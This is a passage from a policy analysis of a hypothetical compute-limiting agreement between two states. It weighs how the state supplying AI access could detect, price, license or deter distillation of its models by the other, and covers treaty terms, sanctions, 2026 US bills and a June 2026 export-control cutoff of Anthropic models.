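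Limiting secrecy to the most sensitive users would still leave a large gap in detection. If 100,000 officials each received 20,000 tokens a day through a confidential service, they would receive 2 billion tokens a day in total. In two days, B could collect as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1, and in 50 days it could collect 100 billion tokens.

A could keep the times and sizes of requests and delete their text. Khilar's timing test would still work, but it could not distinguish distillation from heavy use by a government office. Alternatively, a classifier could run inside a sealed system that reported only alarms and totals to A, and staff could read the text only if officials from both countries agreed. B could block an investigation by refusing consent, so the agreement would have to specify what happens if it refuses.

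A could protect B better, while preserving some evidence, by keeping only hashes of its answers. Inspectors could later compare these with B's training data. An independent body would need to hold the secret key used to compute the hashes, since A could otherwise guess the contents of a short answer and check whether the hash matched. Like any search for exact matches, this method would miss answers that B rewrote before training.

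Cooperation among A's companies would make B even more reluctant. To spot a distillation campaign spread across several services, the companies would have to compare records of what B's officials were doing. They could exchange hashes and account numbers instead of text, but even those could reveal which ministries were working on the same project.

### Who could judge a disputed finding

In the current disputes, the accusers both collect and interpret the evidence, and China rejects their conclusions. American policy does not depend on settling these disputes. Qian, a commentator quoted by ASIS International, observes that beliefs about China's rise in AI shape US policy "whether fully substantiated or not". B would want a higher standard of proof before losing access that it had given up compute to get.

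The MIRI draft gives the United States and China the leading roles in its governing council and supports each country's own verification work. This suits two states that do not trust each other's inspectors. But if A and B had the same arrangement, the accuser and the accused would judge the case together, and either could block a decision.

A standing technical panel could be more independent if neither side chose all its members. It would need access to A's records and B's training data, and each government would have to trust it not to pass secrets to the other. Qualified members might be hard to find, because many specialists in frontier models have worked for the companies whose evidence they would judge.

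The panel could ask A to choose its test and threshold before seeing B's model. Khilar similarly recorded 68 predictions in advance, of which 52 held. The panel could then mix B's model with others whose training history it knew, some distilled from A's model and some not, and have analysts test them all without knowing which was which. The analysts' error rate on the known models would help the panel judge the result for B.

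The panel would also need to know that the records were genuine. A's companies could alter a log after a dispute began, or B could falsely claim that they had. To guard against both, A could deposit a hash of each day's records with the panel, which would make any later change detectable. If B's gateway also signed every request, B could not plausibly deny sending them, though it could still dispute how it had used the answers.

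## What an agreement could say about distillation, and whether a state would comply

Neither usage limits nor detection would reliably stop B from distilling A's models. Negotiators would therefore have to decide how much distillation to permit, and give B reasons to comply even when A could not detect a violation. They could ban training on A's answers, charge B for the compute used to generate them, license a few student models, lower B's quota in advance, or offer finished services instead of general access.

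### A ban on training with the answers

Negotiators who wanted a ban could borrow wording from a US bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in April. The bill covers the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model, but only if the user got round access controls, used false credentials, or broke terms that specifically prohibit such training. Officials could infer that purpose from the volume and timing of the requests, their concentration on particular capabilities, or a match with another model's development schedule.

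The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that this definition is too broad because it relies heavily on terms of service. In an agreement between states, the same wording would let A's companies change B's obligations by rewriting their terms. A treaty would need its own definition that settles awkward cases, such as a programmer in B who asks A's model to fix a bug in training software.

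The MIRI draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would limit training runs above 10²² FLOP to techniques on an approved list, which also covers methods of data generation. The drafters could ban distillation from another member's model in these runs by leaving it off the list, and the inspectors who already check the training code would look for it. But smaller runs need no approval, and a modest distillation run stays well below the threshold.

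The ban would therefore burden a state most if it complied. B could cheat with sixteen chips and a few engineers who kept the work secret, whereas complying would mean keeping text from A's model out of every training set, including anything B's own workers had written with it.

### Charging the teacher's compute to the recipient

Instead of banning distillation, the agreement could count A's contribution towards B's quota. The MIRI draft does not do this. It defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's weights, so the student's total excludes the compute used to generate the teacher's answers. The recitals of the EU's AI Act do count compute used to generate synthetic data towards a model's training total, but they do not specify how to count answers bought from another company's model.

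The size of the charge depends greatly on what the rule includes. Suppose A's model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and uses 200 billion parameters per token. B's one unit performs about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year.

| What the agreement charges to B | FLOP | Share of B's yearly quota |
|---|---|---|
| Training a 32-billion-parameter student on 100 billion tokens | 2 × 10²² | 0.05% |
| Generating those 100 billion tokens on A's chips | 4 × 10²² | 0.1% |
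| Generating everything B's 20 million workers receive in a year | 6 × 10²⁵ | About 150% |
| A's whole training run for the teacher | 10²⁶ | 250% |

If only the tokens B used in distillation counted against its compute quota, the deduction would be too small to notice. If A could not tell those tokens from ordinary use and counted all of them, the deduction would exceed B's entire quota, and the access would no longer compensate B for its lower quota. Deducting the compute for the teacher's whole training run would use up thirty months of B's quota, as much as training a frontier model from scratch. Deducting a fraction of that compute might be fairer, but A trained the teacher for all its customers, and there is no obvious way to calculate B's share.

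A multiplier would be simpler. If distillation triples the value of B's training compute, the agreement could count each FLOP used to train a distilled model as three. The multiplier would have to cover the base model and the reinforcement learning as well as the fine-tuning, because fine-tuning alone uses so little compute. But a developer that declared its distilled model would use up its quota three times as fast as one that did not, so the rule would reward concealment unless inspectors could find undeclared distilled models by other means.

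### Licensed students and lower quotas

Licensing distillation would give B a reason to declare its students. The agreement could, for example, allow B two distilled models every three years, each with an agreed size, subject and teacher. A could even supply full reasoning traces for training these models, so that B got a better student from less data. The MIRI draft has a similar provision for other purposes, which would let its technical body grant exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the normal training limit. The body could also demand copies of any monitored model during and after training.

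Licensing would be hard to reverse. Once B held the weights, it could copy them, continue training them with reinforcement learning, or use the licensed model to train an unlicensed one. Inspectors also could no longer treat A's answers in B's files as suspicious, because B would have a right to keep them for the licensed project. A could reduce this problem by requiring B to store those answers in one monitored facility, but B could still collect others through ordinary use.

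The negotiators could instead assume that B will distil and set B's quota accordingly. If A wants an effective training advantage of 10 to 1 and expects distillation to give B a threefold gain, it would offer B a third of a unit instead of one. Inspectors would then have no distillation rule to enforce. But B would have to distil to reach the intended level, and if it didn't, its real disadvantage would be 30 to 1. It would also face a 30 to 1 disadvantage in chips for running models, where distillation doesn't help. The negotiators could avoid this disadvantage in chips by lowering only B's training limit and not its stock of chips.

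They would still have to guess the gain, and revise the guess as methods changed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. By that estimate, a distillation gain of 3 equals about a year of ordinary progress, and a threefold error in the guess would also equal about a year. Under their draft, the head of the technical body could change a training limit at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. B would want a similar veto, because otherwise A could reduce B's quota after B had signed by announcing a higher estimate of the gain.

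### Finished services

A could also sell B results instead of general access. A's companies might translate documents, read medical scans or check tax returns, and return only the finished work. The output of a service that reads scans contains no reasoning about unrelated subjects, so a distiller could learn little from it about writing software. The distiller could still copy the ability to read scans, but A might accept that.

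This would protect A fairly well if the services stayed narrow, though Chinese developers have reportedly distilled a coding assistant, which is also a finished service. But it would cause problems for B. Leicht argues that an economy learns how to use AI by letting many firms try it, and that access through approved products would stifle this. A would also decide which of B's industries got services and when, and there might be none for B's farmers or shipbuilders. Many governments would rather have fewer tokens of a general model than more of a service designed abroad, so A would probably have to offer money or extra chips as well.

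### When complying pays

If B breaks the agreed terms, A's obvious response is to end the service. B would then lose access to A's models but keep the student model it distilled. Whether this threat deters B depends on how much B values future access compared with the student.

No published study appears to have worked this out for a state in B's position, so the calculation here uses invented numbers. Let V be the value to B of continued access, and S the value of a student that B has to rely on after a cut-off. F is the cost of any further penalty, and p is the chance that A discovers the distillation and ends the service. If A doesn't discover it, the student still adds a smaller amount, b, because B can use it for work it wants to hide from A. Complying is then worth V, and distilling is worth

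(1 − p)(V + b) + p(S − F)

As long as V + F is larger than S, B does better by complying when

p > b / (b + V + F − S)

Suppose access is worth 10 points a year more than the best open-weight model, and the agreement has five years left, so V is 50. B's student is worth 8 points in its first year. If the frontier keeps advancing, the student loses half its value each year and is worth 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5, or 15.5, over the five years. If the agreement freezes the frontier, the student stays worth 8 points a year, or 40 in total. The table sets b at 5 and assumes that any cut-off comes at the start.

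| | Frontier keeps moving | Frontier frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Five years of access (V) | 50 | 50 |
| Five years of the student alone (S) | 15.5 | 40 |
| What B loses in a cut-off (V − S) | 34.5 | 10 |
| Chance of detection needed to deter B, with no other penalty | 13% | 33% |
| Chance needed with a further penalty of 20 points | 8% | 14% |

If the frontier is frozen, A has to catch B more than twice as often. If B also used reinforcement learning to make its student as good as A's model, S would equal V, and the threat of a cut-off would not deter B.

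Researchers disagree about whether a compute cap would stop frontier models from improving. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects models to keep improving under a cap because developers would find better data and algorithms. Access would then remain valuable, and A could withhold each new model from B until B had passed its latest inspection. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods to stop that progress. If their restrictions worked, A would soon have no new models to withhold.

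The draft therefore depends on heavier penalties. Countries outside the agreement would have no right to AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence. Members could impose sanctions on a state that worked towards superintelligence and, as a last resort, disrupt its facilities. Those threats would give B a far stronger reason to comply than the threat of losing API access.

A cut-off would also end B's use of A's chips, which distillation cannot replace. If B's 20 million workers switched to a 32-billion-parameter student and used as many tokens as before, running it would take up nearly a quarter of B's one-unit quota. A student as large as A's model would need about one and a half times the whole quota, so about a third of the workers would have to go without even if B stopped all training. This gives A some leverage over B even if frontier models stop improving, and the leverage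 is strongest if B's economy has come to depend on heavy use.

B has more reason to distil near the end of a fixed term. With one year left, continued access is worth 10 points, but a student of a moving frontier is worth 15.5 because it keeps working after the agreement expires. If losing access were the only penalty, B would distil in that year even if A were certain to find out. Finke sees a related problem with fixed terms, since developers who expect a cap to expire can use the last months to prepare for larger projects. The two sides could avoid a final year by renewing the agreement each year for a new five-year term.

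### The recipient's fear of a cut-off

The calculation so far assumes that A ends the service only if B cheats. Events in June 2026 gave other states reason to doubt this. On 12 June, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the ban applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

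Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that night to be sure of complying, although the government had not asked for a general shutdown. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it an escalation in export controls on AI models and advises companies to assess whether they need to check their users' nationality.

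MacCarthy and Schonander report that by 14 July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved US users. So foreign customers had lost Fable 5 for about a month at most. But they had no warning and had done nothing to cause the ban, and some were in allied countries.

Governments and officials abroad responded cautiously. The European Union stressed the importance of digital sovereignty, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, said his country wanted strategic autonomy by working with trusted partners, and that it was too early to tell how such orders would affect the spread of US technology. Saif Khan, a former adviser at the US Commerce Department, expected much of the world to lean at least slightly towards Chinese open-weight models. The US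 government continued to recruit partners, and 35 countries signed its declaration on AI opportunity. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who announced the signings, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive".

The June order concerned commercial customers. A treaty would discourage A from taking such a step but would not rule it out. Leicht warned before the order that the US government tends to combine its sources of leverage, for example by threatening to withhold intelligence to settle a trade dispute. B could therefore lose its access in a dispute over tariffs even if it complied fully with the agreement.

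This fear is more likely to push an honest state into distilling if the frontier is frozen than if it keeps moving. Suppose there is a chance q that A ends the service for its own reasons, leaving B with nothing if it has complied and with its student model if it has distilled. Take the same numbers, with a 25% chance of detection and a further penalty of 20 points. B complies as long as q is below 39% if the frontier keeps moving, but only if q is below 9% if the frontier is frozen, because the student is then much better insurance.

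Open-weight models already provide some of that insurance, because B could download one on the day its access was cut off. The motive to distil is therefore strongest in fields where open models lag far behind frontier models.

A could also arrange to lose more if it cut off B's access. Leicht proposes that US allies offer American companies cheap power and good terms for data centres in return for a contractual guarantee of frontier access. If a company broke the guarantee, its data centre would lose the power supply. If the US government forced the company to break it, the government would anger companies at home. B could ask for the same arrangement, but the data centres would put A's chips on B's territory. A would want the chips to count as its own and would worry that B might seize them, so each side would hold something the other valued.

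B might prefer to keep its surplus chips in sealed storage, under joint inspection, and take them back if A ended the service without proving a breach. This would make A's promise more believable than a clause that only raised B's quota. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the quickest planned build of a gigawatt-scale one would take twelve. A state that also had to buy new chips could wait much longer. But the storage is a risk for A, because B could break the seals whenever it chose.

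Licensing B to keep a student model would address the same fear at less risk. If B could lawfully keep one model good enough to run its hospitals and ministries for a year, it would have less need for a secret one. A would know how much capability the licence gave its rival.

### Penalties beyond losing access

In the calculation, a further penalty lowers the detection rate that A needs, and lowers it most when the frontier is frozen. The United States has several penalties available but has hardly used them against distillers so far. As of mid-October, it had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

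The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would make penalties more likely. As introduced, the bill would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign distillers and the resale networks that help them. The department would publish a list of the distillers, and a committee of officials would then vote on whether to put offenders on the Entity List. The vote would cover only attacks made after the first assessment, which gives companies a chance to stop. The president could also freeze the distillers' property in the United States.

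The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0, according to the bill tracker The Lobby (2026). The bill had not become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* suggests that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October.

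Two bipartisan bills would also strengthen defences. One would let AI developers share information about distillation attacks (Office of Rep. George Whitesides), and the other would produce federal guidance (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommends sharing threat information and imposing costs on "illicit extraction".

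An agreement could change whom the Theft Act covers. The bill exempts training that the model's owner has authorised, so a company in B with a licence to distil would be safe from sanctions. A company without a licence could be sanctioned even if B were a close ally, because the bill's definition of an offender includes any foreign company that distils an American closed model without permission.

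According to Just Security, an advantage of letting the president decide whether to impose sanctions is that the president could withhold them while a company negotiated, and drop them if it stopped distilling and made verifiable commitments. This discretion is a risk for B, because A could threaten sanctions during an unrelated dispute or ignore a breach by a favoured partner. B would want the agreement to fix the penalties in advance and require a finding from an independent panel before A imposes them. A would lose some bargaining power, but B could more easily weigh a predictable penalty before deciding whether to cheat.

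It is uncertain how much sanctions would hurt. A state that had accepted a low quota would already need fewer imported chips, so the Entity List's export restrictions might have little effect. According to Just Security's earlier account, listed Chinese technology companies had set up new subsidiaries within weeks to continue the restricted work. The account proposes an intermediate step that would bar US cloud providers from supplying training compute to listed developers, followed by a full freeze on the developers' property if they did not stop. It also warns that China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, as it has before. Sokhansanj thinks sanctions may be more useful as punishment or foreign policy than as a way to stop distillation.

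### Leaving the agreement

B might not need to cheat if it could distil while the agreement allowed it and then leave. Finke surveyed arms-control, nuclear and environmental treaties and found that none of them lists conditions under which the whole treaty ends. They mainly regulate how a single state may withdraw. Two of them, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, call for a departing state to explain what extraordinary events forced it out. Such explanations do not always satisfy the other members. The United Nations, for example, does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

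Finke recommends a four-month notice period for an agreement that limits AI training, which is shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements compared in an earlier study. Finke bases this on how long it takes to build a data centre, because members need to be able to react if an outsider starts to catch up. B's access raises a different problem, because even a week's notice would give B time to collect a large training set.

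A long notice period for B therefore harms A less than it might seem, because B could have collected the same answers before giving notice. A could also stop supplying newer models once B announced its departure. If A were the one leaving, B would benefit a lot from a long notice period because it would need time to restore its own computing power. The two periods could differ, for example twelve months for A and four for B.

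If the agreement did not mention a cut-off, B might try to invoke the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows a state to withdraw after a fundamental change in circumstances that formed an essential basis of its consent. Access to A's models would surely have been such a basis for B. But the parties must not have foreseen the change, and since June 2026 no negotiator could plausibly claim to have overlooked the possibility of a cut-off. B would therefore need an explicit clause that released it from its quota when the service stopped.

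Finke also assumes that no member could switch off another's computers, and concludes that great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. B's reputation would not suffer if it secretly trained a student model that nobody could trace to A's answers, and it would suffer little from an open departure if other states thought A had broken its promise first.

An agreement could give B more reason to stay by raising its quota in stages. Finke prefers a series of gradual increases in the training limit to a single end date. If each increase depended on B passing an inspection, B would risk losing future increases as well as its access if it distilled in secret. The increases would also reduce B's need to distil, because it could train more models of its own. A would have to agree to let its lead shrink over time, but it might prefer that to losing the same lead through distilled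 copies it could not count.
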